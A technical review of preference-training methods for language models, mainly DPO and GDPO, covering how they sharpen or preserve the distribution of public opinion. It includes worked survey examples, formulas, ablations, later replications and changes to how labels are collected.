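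Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter research model from 2023. Both are very small by current standards. The researchers set β to 0.1.

### How GDPO separates a belief from its wording

GDPO trains the probability of a belief and the probability of its wording with separate losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDPO}} = \underbrace{-\sum_b p^*(b \mid x)\log p_\theta(b \mid x)}_{\text{calibration}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(m_b(y_b, y_l)\big)\big]}_{\text{belief-conditioned preference}}$$

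Here p\* is the target distribution, p_θ is the model's distribution over belief tokens, y_b is a reply that expresses belief b, and y_l is a reply that expresses another belief. The margin m_b is the usual DPO margin, except that every probability in it is conditional on the belief:

$$m_b(y_b, y_l) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid b, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid b, x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid b, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid b, x)}\right]$$

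The calibration term is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the model's shares equal the target shares. Its slope with respect to the logit for belief b is p_θ(b | x) − p\*(b | x), the model's share minus the public's share. On the European Union question, if the model chooses "somewhat good" 81.5% of the time and the public's figure is 56%, training on this term lowers that token's logit. If the model chooses "very bad" 1.7% of the time instead of 8%, training raises that token's logit. These adjustments stop when the shares agree, whereas DPO's stop when its predicted win rates are right, which at β = 0.1 can leave the shares badly wrong.

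The preference term contains no disagreement. Americans may be divided on foreign products, but after the token for "somewhat bad", the reply about the local economy is right and the reply about growth is wrong. A small β doesn't harm the belief shares in this term, since nobody wants a model to state one belief and then argue for another. Yao and colleagues also describe a variant based on KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), another preference training method.

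To use the trained model, one samples a belief token and lets the model write the rest. *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing method, describes picking the most probable belief instead and writing the reply from there. This would lose the calibration, because even a model that matched the American shares perfectly would answer "somewhat good" every time.

### The distances

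Average Jensen–Shannon distances for the United States were as follows.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | With GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |

DPO nearly tripled Pythia's distance from American opinion and increased GPT-2 Large's by almost half. With GDPO, the distances were 44% and 28% lower, respectively, than after SFT.

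If these figures use natural logarithms, Pythia after DPO was about as far off as a model that, on the European Union question, always says "somewhat good" (0.43) or gives every answer equally often (0.31). With GDPO, the error was roughly equivalent to moving eight percentage points from one answer to a neighbouring one (0.07). The comparison is loose because the reported distances are averages over many questions, and the distribution of answers differs between questions.

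The choice of model mattered too. GPT-2 Large with GDPO was still further from American opinion than Pythia was after SFT alone.

Yao and colleagues report that DPO failed to match the target distributions in both the opinion task and the film reviews, while GDPO consistently narrowed the gap during training. The film result rules out synthetic text as the sole cause of this difference.

### Whether the reply follows the label

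A correct distribution over belief tokens is only useful if the replies express the beliefs that the tokens stand for. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured whether the belief token agrees with the description that follows it, whether the belief agrees with the reply, and how similar the reply is to a human-written text that expresses the same opinion. For the last measure, they used the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They found that GDPO did well at this part of the task and that, in testing, it produced minority opinions as well as the majority one.

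These scores belong beside the distances because inconsistent replies can undo good calibration. Suppose a model's tokens match the American shares on the European Union question exactly, but only 70% of its replies express the labelled belief, and the rest express one of the other four at random. Then only 42.5% of the replies express "somewhat good", compared with 56% of the tokens. The total variation distance is 0 for the tokens but 0.15 for the replies, which are what a user sees.

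A model could also fail in the opposite way, by expressing every belief perfectly when given its token but always generating the majority's token when left to select one. High consistency therefore doesn't make up for a large distance.

### Cancellation or sharpening

Yao and colleagues' explanation that conflicting pairs cancel out is partly right. At the start of training the margin is zero, and the average push on a pair of answers is proportional to q − 0.5, where q is the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. If every pair favours "somewhat good", q − 0.5 is 0.5. If 62.5% do, as in the question about foreign products, it is 0.125, so three quarters of the push cancels. An even split would cancel all of it.

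So cancellation slows training, but it doesn't stop the margin from reaching the log-odds of the preference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) supports this reading. It treats DPO as ordinary logistic prediction, where contradictory labels are routine and the model learns from them how uncertain to be.

The American results are hard to explain by cancellation alone. If conflicting pairs cancelled out, DPO would leave a model roughly where SFT had put it. Instead, Pythia moved much further from the target, from 0.122 to 0.352. Sharpening predicts this kind of movement.

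It also predicts about the right size. For the European Union question, full training at β = 0.1 from a reference policy that already matches the public produces a distance of 0.43. If training stops when each margin is a quarter of the way to its final value, the model answers "somewhat good" 95% of the time and the distance is 0.35. (If the published figures use base-2 logarithms, about a sixth of the way is enough.) Pythia's result therefore doesn't require nearly full training. One survey question can't represent hundreds, but the numbers are at least compatible.

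The two models' distances also differed less after DPO (0.033) than after SFT (0.139). Sharpening would have this effect, since at β = 0.1 the starting policy has little influence on a fully trained model. This is weak evidence for sharpening, because there are only two models and distances tend to differ less as they approach their maximum.

A distance cannot show which way a model moved. If DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the lost probability may go to a third belief. A model might also sharpen towards the wrong answer if its thirty pairs happened to favour that answer. On the European Union question, always choosing the runner-up, "somewhat bad", gives a distance of 0.62 with natural logarithms. The reported averages are well below that, which suggests that such mistakes were not typical. Yao and colleagues also conclude that DPO skews towards majority preferences,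 which sharpening explains better than cancellation does.

Training the same models at several values of β would be a cleaner test. At β = 1, with a reference that matches the public, full training on the European Union question should end at a distance of about 0.22 instead of 0.43. If the damage didn't shrink as β rose, sharpening would not explain it.

Developers could easily miss the damage, because a common way to monitor DPO is to check how often the model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* defines this accuracy by the sign of the margin and gives half credit for ties. If the reference policy already matches public opinion and training leaves it unchanged, every margin is zero, so every pair is a tie and the accuracy is 50%. A sharpened policy distorts public opinion, yet it scores 62.5%, the highest possible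 accuracy, on pairs that set "somewhat good" against "somewhat bad" in the foreign-products question.

### The reward margins

Yao and colleagues' second piece of evidence is that margins on minority pairs were negative under DPO. Under GDPO, minority preferences improved as well.

The DPO part of this result must hold because the margins of a pair in its two orders sum to zero, so DPO cannot raise both.

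GDPO escapes this because conditioning on the belief changes what the margin compares. The margin for the growth reply over the local-economy reply now assumes the token "somewhat good". The margin for the local-economy reply over the growth reply assumes the token "somewhat bad". These two quantities involve different probabilities:

$$m_{\text{good}}(y_{\text{good}}, y_{\text{bad}}) \neq -\,m_{\text{bad}}(y_{\text{bad}}, y_{\text{good}}) \quad \text{in general}$$

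Both can be positive, and in a well-trained model both should be.

A positive minority margin under GDPO shows that the model can produce arguments for the minority view when the minority's token comes first, but the margin does not depend on how often that token comes up. A model that gave the token for "somewhat bad" a probability of one in a million could have the same margins as one that gave it 30%. The Jensen–Shannon distances are better evidence that minority views appear at the right rate.

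### What each part of GDPO contributed

Yao and colleagues also trained models with each of GDPO's two terms alone. The calibration term closed the gap between the model and the survey, but the belief-conditioned preference term did not.

This is unsurprising given the formulas. The preference term contains only the probabilities of text that comes after the belief token, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing that token at the right rate. It can affect the rate only as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the token and the text. Ordinary DPO does act on the token, because it compares whole answers, including the token, but it also sharpens the belief shares along with everything else.

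GDPO is partly a preference method, but the ablation shows that its gains in matching public opinion come from a supervised loss on known opinion shares. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn these shares when trained on them directly. It doesn't show that a model could have learned them through a better way of handling preference pairs.

GDPO also received more exact data than DPO. Its loss contains the survey's percentages, whereas DPO gets pairs that contain a noisy copy of them. With thirty pairs made from the European Union question, the shares among the preferred answers would typically differ from the survey's by a total variation of about 0.12. That error is too small to account for Pythia's 0.352 on its own, so most of DPO's failure has to come from how its loss uses the data.

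SFT is a fairer comparison for GDPO than DPO is. If SFT was trained to imitate the preferred answers, as is common before DPO, its models learned from beliefs sampled in the survey's proportions. That training is a noisy version of the calibration term, which would explain why SFT came fairly close. In that case, the improvement from 0.122 with SFT to 0.068 with GDPO is partly due to GDPO using exact percentages instead of about thirty samples per question. The much larger difference between GDPO and DPO is mostly due to the harm that DPO did.

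### Limits of the experiment

The results show whether the models can predict opinion on new questions only if the test questions were kept out of training. Wu and colleagues used 2,088 GlobalOpinionQA questions covering 131 countries, with 35% in a training set, 8% in a validation set and 57% in a test set. They kept every country's version of a question in the same set, so a model could not be trained on Canada's answer and tested on America's. Yao and colleagues do not state that they held out whole questions. If some questions appeared in both training and testing, GDPO's low distances partly reflect memorisation. The case against DPO would be slightly stronger, because DPO would have missed shares that were in its own training data.

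GDPO also requires data on the share of people who hold each belief. A developer can take these shares from a survey, but most of what people ask chatbots has never been in a survey, and for those prompts the model has to generalise from the questions it has seen. Someone also has to define the possible beliefs for each question and label every answer with one. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no training method can recover options that the data never offered, and that recalibration can only redistribute probability among the answers a system already represents. A person who thinks foreign products are good for consumers and terrible for workers may not fit any of the belief tokens.

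Each population needed its own model, so matching the United States, Pakistan and South Africa took three models. Covering all 131 countries in Wu and colleagues' data would take 131. Each model would match only a national average, and might not match the regions or age groups within that country.

The age of the models also limits the result. DPO's formula doesn't depend on a model's size, so there is no obvious reason for sharpening to disappear in larger models, but the amount of damage could change a great deal. If earlier stages of training had already removed most of a model's variety, as in one of the Olmo 3 lines, DPO might increase the distance less, even if the final distance was worse.

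### Later tests and criticism

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the Jensen–Shannon results. Several later papers use GDPO as a baseline or train models with DPO on group opinions, but they measure other things.

*A-IPO* comes closest. Wang, Ali and colleagues trained the same two models on an extended version of the American part of GlobalOpinionQA, with 3,968 training examples and 496 test examples. For each question, they made the most popular option the preferred answer and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. This removes the conflict between pairs, but it also changes the aim, since a model that always gives the majority view would now be doing exactly what it was trained to do. The win rate in the table is the share of cases in which GPT-4 judged the model's reply better than the reference reply. The other metrics measure consistency with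 the intended opinion and similarity to a reference text. Higher scores are better on every metric.

| Model and measure | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, win rate | 36.8 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| GPT-2 Large, intention consistency | 75.5 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, reply matches intention | 49.0 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, similarity to reference | 32.7 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B, win rate | 35.1 | 44.2 | 45.3 |
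| Pythia-2.8B, intention consistency | 54.9 | 68.3 | 67.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B, reply matches intention | 19.6 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B, similarity to reference | 33.1 | 35.7 | 36.2 |

DPO beat SFT in every comparison, though it had done worse than SFT at matching the belief shares. The models and the underlying survey were the same, so the contrast probably comes largely from the change of target. DPO is good at giving the majority's answer but bad at reproducing the full spread of answers. GDPO led DPO by only 0.5 and 1.1 points, differences that mean very little because a win rate near 50% on 496 test cases has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Belief calibration offered no benefit in a test where one answer was always right.

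GDPO scored only 26.5 on whether Pythia's reply matches the intention. This measure isn't identical to the consistency scores that Yao and colleagues used, but such a low score suggests that a small model may output a belief and then fail to express it in its reply, which would make calibrated tokens misleading.

Wang, Ali and colleagues also criticise GDPO in principle. They object that it depends on an external belief distribution and on accurate labels, which is fair. They also object that the reward has no separate term for belief, so GDPO cannot widen the margin for answers that fit the belief better. This seems less serious, because the belief already determines which reply wins each comparison, and wider margins wouldn't bring the shares any closer to a survey's. Their formal argument also omits the calibration term, the part of GDPO that matches the belief distribution, although they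 include it when they first describe the method.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested GDPO on newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2B. One task was to write book reviews from Goodreads, with the rating as the group label, much as in the film task. GDPO did poorly, scoring 0.50 with Qwen3-8B for word overlap with a real review (ROUGE-1). A standard reinforcement learning method called GRPO and the researchers' personalised version of GRPO both scored 0.61. GDPO was also behind on most measures in the other two tasks.

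This is weaker evidence against GDPO than it appears. The reinforcement learning methods were trained to maximise word overlap, the same measure the test uses, and GDPO was not. The study also describes GDPO as DPO conditioned on user clusters and does not measure whether ratings come out in the right proportions. When the researchers assigned people to clusters at random, their own method lost its advantage, and its accuracy declined gradually as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones. If GDPO, which also needs labels, is equally sensitive, carelessly assigned belief labels would considerably worsen its performance.

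*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used DPO to train separate models for different social groups, starting from four base models. It measured how often a model's top answer matched its group's most common answer on questions held out from training. Every group's score rose, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened. Each model also chose its own group's favourite answer more often, and other groups' favourites less often, than its base model had. The study concludes that the gain was specific to the group and not "sharpening", by which it means a drift towards answers that are popular with everyone. DPO could still have sharpened each group's own opinions, which the score cannot detect because it counts only the top answer. A model that gives the group's favourite answer 56% of the time scores the same as one that gives it 99.98% of the time.

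## Changing how preference data are collected and labelled

DPO training settles where the model's predicted preferences agree with the labels, so a developer could leave the loss alone and change the labels instead. The condition for a single pair shows which labels would work. If the trained policy is to equal the target p, the share q of comparisons that answer i wins against answer j must satisfy

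$$\log\frac{q_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}} = \beta\log\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)} - \beta\log\frac{p_j}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)}$$

If a population splits 80 to 20 on a question and the reference policy is uniform, the reference probabilities cancel. For DPO with β = 0.1 to reproduce that split, the log-odds of preferring the majority's answer must be 0.1 × log 4, or 0.139, so that answer should win 53.5% of comparisons. If labellers simply picked their own view, it would win 80%, and full training on their labels would almost eliminate the minority's answer.

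The next table gives the percentage of comparisons that the majority's answer should win for the same 80–20 target, depending on the starting model.

| Reference policy (majority's answer / minority's answer) | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 94.1% | 56.9% |
| 50% / 50% | 80% | 53.5% |
| 80% / 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% / 5% | 17.4% | 46.1% |

If the reference model already gives each answer as often as the public does, the labels should favour each answer in half the comparisons. If it overstates the majority view, the labels should favour the minority's answer in more than half, even though only one person in five holds that view.

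Honest labellers would produce these percentages only by chance, so someone has to calculate them from the target shares and the reference policy's shares. A developer who trains in rounds needs new labels each time, because every round has a new reference policy. Anyone who has the target shares can also train on them directly, as the calibration term in GDPO does. The formula is therefore probably more useful for judging other changes to preference data than for generating labels.

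### How small labelling errors grow

Dividing by β, which sharpens honest labels, also magnifies errors in calculated ones. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons of one pair, and the true rate is the required 53.5%. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points. If the observed rate is one standard error too high, full training at β = 0.1 produces a model that gives the majority's answer 88% of the time instead of 80%. If it is one standard error too low, the model gives that answer 68% of the time.

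Near an even split, N comparisons leave a standard error of about 2/√N in the log-odds of the preference, and 2/(β√N) in the log-odds of the model's answers. Reducing the standard error of the 80% share to one percentage point takes about 100,000 comparisons of that one pair. A survey that asked people directly which answer they agreed with would need 1,600 respondents for the same precision. With thirty comparisons, about as many as Yao and colleagues had per question, the range within one standard error is 9% to 99%, though learning from many questions at once should narrow it.

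Collecting preferences from more people doesn't correct bias. If the majority's answer wins two percentage points more often than it should because it is slightly better written, its share rises from 80% to 90%. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the same bias would raise its share by only two points.

### One label per pair

Developers seldom have 1,000 labels for a pair of responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists a single annotator per prompt for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. A pair with one label always looks unanimous, even when the population is almost evenly split, so its DPO loss has no finite minimiser.

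Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds scale, on which a small increase in a preference near certainty (from 99% to 99.9%) counts as much as a large increase from an even split (from 50% to 91%). Their alternative loss, IPO, keeps the target margin finite.

The harm from single labels depends on how the model generalises. A dataset might contain 1,000 differently worded pairs that set the same two beliefs against each other, with one label per pair and 535 labels favouring the majority's belief. A model that memorised every pair would push 535 margins towards infinity in one direction and 465 in the other. A model that treated all wordings of a belief alike would in effect be trained on one pair with 1,000 labels, and would settle at a finite margin that matches the 535 to 465 split. Real language models presumably fall between the two, and move towards memorising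 as training goes on.

### Probability that leaves the data

Even perfect labels determine only the ratios between the answers' probabilities. If training halved the probability of all five answers to the European Union question, the margins and the loss would stay the same. The lost probability would go to text outside the data, such as a refusal or nonsense.

DPO's penalty is supposed to keep the whole policy near the reference. But *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that a weaker penalty, which covers only the answers in the dataset, leads to exactly the same loss. Under the weaker penalty, the best policy gives every answer in the data, including the preferred ones, at most 37% (1/e) of its reference probability. The proof assumes that some answer outside the data scores at least as well as those in it,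 which is easy to satisfy when only two of countless possible answers are recorded.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. As Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, and harmless variants such as "yes" gained. As OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. (These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs.)

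Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the model represents words. In a simplified example, each word has one number for how far it agrees, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training shifts the model's internal state by the difference between the numbers for "No" and "Never", −1 − (−2) = +1, and each word's score then changes in proportion to its own number. The score for "Never" falls by 2, the score for "No" falls by 1 and the score for "Yes" rises by 1. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises the score of the word with the opposite meaning.

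Survey answers often lie along a scale, such as from "very bad" to "very good". If a model represents them that way, training it to prefer "somewhat bad" to "very bad" could make it say "somewhat good" more often. Razin and colleagues found that this kind of displacement is worst when the model's internal representations of the two compared answers are similar, and that removing such pairs works better than adding a supervised term to the loss. They tested this on refusals of unsafe requests, where DPO had cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Applied to opinions, this filtering would tend to discard comparisons between neighbouring views. A developer could still recover the balance between "somewhat bad" and "very bad" by comparing each with "somewhat good", but the errors from both comparisons would add up.

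Studies from 2026 still find that DPO can make preferred answers less likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes this as a critical issue for DPO and similar methods. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured how log-probabilities changed in Pythia-410M, a small research model, after DPO on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.9, which makes them about 150,000 times less likely. It fell by 26.35 for rejected answers and 27.55 for unrelated ones, but rose by 5.85 for the model's own most probable output. Extending the supervised training before DPO didn't help, as the log-probability of preferred answers then fell by 12.2.

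Once a preferred response starts to lose probability, it tends to keep losing it. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries for four passes through the data at β = 0.01. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass and 34.7% after four. At β = 0.05, one of Zhang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter models collapsed into counting "1, 2, 3" or repeating itself, and they had to raise β to 0.2.

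Poor coverage causes a related error. If a rare opinion appears in only a few comparisons and happens to win them, DPO treats the result as reliable. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, explain that DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy the model could learn, including bad ones. Theorists measure coverage with a coefficient that is 1 when a policy gives answers in the same proportions as the data. It is 100 for a policy that always gives an answer found in 1% of the data. DPO's guarantee uses the largest coefficient among these policies, so it can be very weak even if the data cover the target distribution well.

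A test that only rescales the probabilities of the survey answers to sum to 100% would miss displacement, so it also has to report their total probability before rescaling.

### Repeated labels, soft labels and first choices

Collecting several labels for each pair replaces an observed preference rate of 0% or 100% with one closer to the true rate, which usually gives the loss a finite minimum again. The extra labels do not reduce sharpening, and only make DPO reach the sharpened policy more reliably.

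A soft label records the percentage, so the loss for the pair is the same as with unlimited comparisons. With a soft label of 53.5%, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.139, so a developer who knows the target and the reference can write the right label into the data without recruiting 100,000 people. The model still has to learn the label very precisely, because keeping the 80% share within one percentage point requires a predicted preference within about 0.16 percentage points of 53.5%.

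Ratings are a different kind of graded label, and they are easy to mistake for soft labels. A rating gap measures how much better one answer is, whereas a soft label measures how often people prefer it. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add rating gaps to DPO and show that accurate ratings let a model learn from far fewer comparisons. But in one of their methods the ratings enter the best policy as an extra factor on top of the usual one:

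$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta_1}\right)$$

Here r̂ is the rating and β₁ sets how much to trust it. If the ratings agree with the scores implied by the comparisons, the exponent on the population's shares rises from 1/β to 1/β + 1/β₁. The method therefore sharpens the distribution more than DPO does, which is reasonable for finding good answers but unhelpful for matching opinions.

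Asking people for their favourite among all the options changes more. In the example about emissions policy, 45% of people rank faster cuts first, 10% the current pace and 45% slower cuts, yet the current pace beats each alternative when people compare two options at a time. Suppose instead that each person picks a favourite, and the developer records it as beating each of the other two. Faster cuts now beat the current pace by 45 to 10, because people who favour slower cuts no longer vote on that pair. With a uniform reference and β = 1, DPO reproduces the split of 45%, 10% and 45% exactly.

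At β = 0.1, the same data produce shares of 50%, almost zero and 50%. This still erases the smallest group, but the total variation distance from the first choices is 0.10, compared with 0.69 for ordinary comparisons. Much of the improvement comes from the tie between the two large groups. Where one answer has a clear lead, as in the European Union question, sharpening is as severe as before.

Full rankings contain the first choices and the order of the remaining options. But if the developer breaks each ranking into all its pairs and mixes them together, the benefit disappears because the current pace wins again.

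### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets have put several of these changes into practice. The earlier one, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 models in late 2023. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and others about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Each rating is linked by a pseudonymous ID to a profile of the person who gave it.

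When labels are linked to annotators' identities, a developer can reweight them to resemble a population, train separate models for different groups, or use the corrections that Shirali and colleagues derived for linked labels. But PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has only one annotator, and the data can't show whether two people would have disagreed about the same set of answers.

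Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment partly to fill that gap. Its annotators live in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. They were told to choose their favourite of four answers based solely on their own opinion, and they explained 44% of their choices.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
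| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Ten annotators are enough to show that people disagree, but too few to measure the split precisely. If half the population prefers an answer, the standard error of a ten-person estimate of that share is 16 percentage points.

The dataset's other main feature is the set of answers people choose from. In a separate survey, 15,000 people in the same five countries picked from prepared answers to everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or travel advice. The answers differed along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People's choices were spread widely over both dimensions.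 Nearly all the English answers from 21 language models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, where they matched 41% of the human scores.

That figure understates the models' popularity because it leaves out every case in which a participant picked the ordinary answer from Llama-3.3-70B, which Americans did 61% of the time. Including those choices moves the human scores towards self-expression, though many people still fall outside the corner where the models fall.

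If four candidate answers all express the same values, labellers can't reveal a preference for different ones. When models generated the four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one with survival values. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write all four together and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for answers with survival values.

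They tested the effect on DPO using prompts from PRISM. A GPT-4o judge always preferred the answer that better expressed one chosen value, and the table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B expressed that value better after training than before.

| Value | Answers from one model, independent | Answers from 21 models, independent | Answers written to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
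| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

One model that wrote varied answers was more useful than 21 models that answered independently. However, the judge always favoured the same side, so these runs did not represent a divided population. They show that DPO can learn a neglected view once the data include it, but not how often a model trained on mixed preferences would express that view. Adding new candidates can also change which answer wins overall, because DPO's ranking depends on the alternatives offered.

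Community Alignment has limits as a source of target distributions. Zhang and colleagues told the model that generated the shared prompts to avoid politics, human rights and several other sensitive subjects, so the prompts with ten or more annotators mostly concern everyday matters. Annotators could raise politics only in prompts they wrote themselves. All annotators needed some English, 69% of those in India were men, and 77% of those in the United States had at least completed post-secondary education. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but not by education, and the researchers warn against treating it as fully representative.

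### Preferring rare answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps DPO's loss but changes how preference pairs are chosen. The model generates a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The usual method pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead prefers the rarest of the answers near the top score and rejects the most common of those near the bottom. Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how infrequent its words are, or by another language model's judgement.

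In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any correctly formatted answer counted as equally good, so DivPO's rule preferred rare answers to common ones. The researchers drew 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid answers. The average was 20% after DPO and 46% after DivPO, with almost the same quality score. When the models kept generating new preference pairs during training, DPO fell to 9% and the best version of DivPO reached 54%. The original model scored 24%, but this isn't quite comparable because fewer than half of its answers were valid and repeats are less common in a smaller set. DivPO also increased the variety of stories by 74.6%.

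Lanchantin and colleagues want equally good answers to be equally likely. That suits invented names, but on the European Union question it would mean 20% for each answer, a total variation distance of 0.40 from American opinion. Their rule depends on how often the model gives an answer, regardless of how many people agree with it. If a model already matched public opinion, the right labels would favour each answer in a pair half the time, but DivPO would always prefer "very good" (6%) to "somewhat good" (56%). The quality threshold could also exclude minority opinions, since a reward model trained on majority preferences may score them too low to count as good.

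A developer could use the same idea to match a population's answers, by preferring whichever answer the model gives too rarely compared with a survey. If the model answered "very bad" 2% of the time and the public 8%, "very bad" would be labelled the preferred answer until the model's rate reached 8%, and the rejected answer if the rate rose above that. The developer would need to know the share of survey respondents who gave each answer, and would need new preference pairs throughout training.

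## Changing the training loss

Labels of the right strength are hard to obtain, so a developer may prefer to keep people's honest choices and change how the loss uses them. The simplest change is to increase β. Setting β = 1 removes the sharpening but leaves the reference policy's bias. Raising β above 1 makes that bias worse because it flattens the public's shares, which gives the reference policy more influence over the result.

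### Separate weights for variety and for the reference

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method of Slocum and colleagues, gives the entropy and cross-entropy parts of the KL penalty their own coefficients, α and β:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At the best policy, r(y) − α log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) has the same value for every answer. Solving for π, and writing the scores as the logarithms of the target shares p, gives

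$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

The same substitution that turns RLHF into DPO turns this objective into a loss on preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

This loss is the same as DPO when α equals β. Setting α = 1 avoids sharpening, and a β near zero removes most of the reference's influence. Slocum and colleagues describe α = 1 as proportional representation, but this is exactly true only if β is zero or the reference is uniform.

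The next table applies the formula to the European Union question with β fixed at 0.1. The reference policy is again the one that leans towards "somewhat bad".

| α/β | Very good | Somewhat good | Somewhat bad | Very bad | Don't know or refused | Total variation from survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | under 0.01% | 99.95% | 0.05% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.44 |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 97.8% | 2.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.42 |
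| 4 | 0.3% | 85.9% | 13.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 5.5% | 55.5% | 26.1% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 0.02 |
| 11 | 6.5% | 52.4% | 26.3% | 8.4% | 6.5% | 0.04 |

Doubling α hardly helps. Most of the improvement comes between α = 4 and α = 10, and Slocum and colleagues tested 4 and 11 but no values in between.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, on the HH-RLHF comparisons. They sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the replies differed in meaning, in content and in the positions they took. They paired each of these three measures of diversity with three measures of quality: win rate on a chatbot benchmark, score from a separate reward model, and closeness to the reference policy. The usual way to get variety from a DPO model is to raise the sampling temperature, and SPL gave a better trade-off than this on all nine pairings. It also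 beat more careful sampling rules on six of them.

SPL works better than raising DPO's sampling temperature because α/β acts like a temperature on the whole answer, which keeps the order of answers from most to least likely. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, so the risk of error builds up over the answer. If the chance of a stray token at each step rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 100-token reply contains none falls from 90% to 37%. At a temperature of 1.4, DPO's stories contained many non-words and fragments of code, while SPL's stories at α/β = 2 were about as varied and mostly readable.

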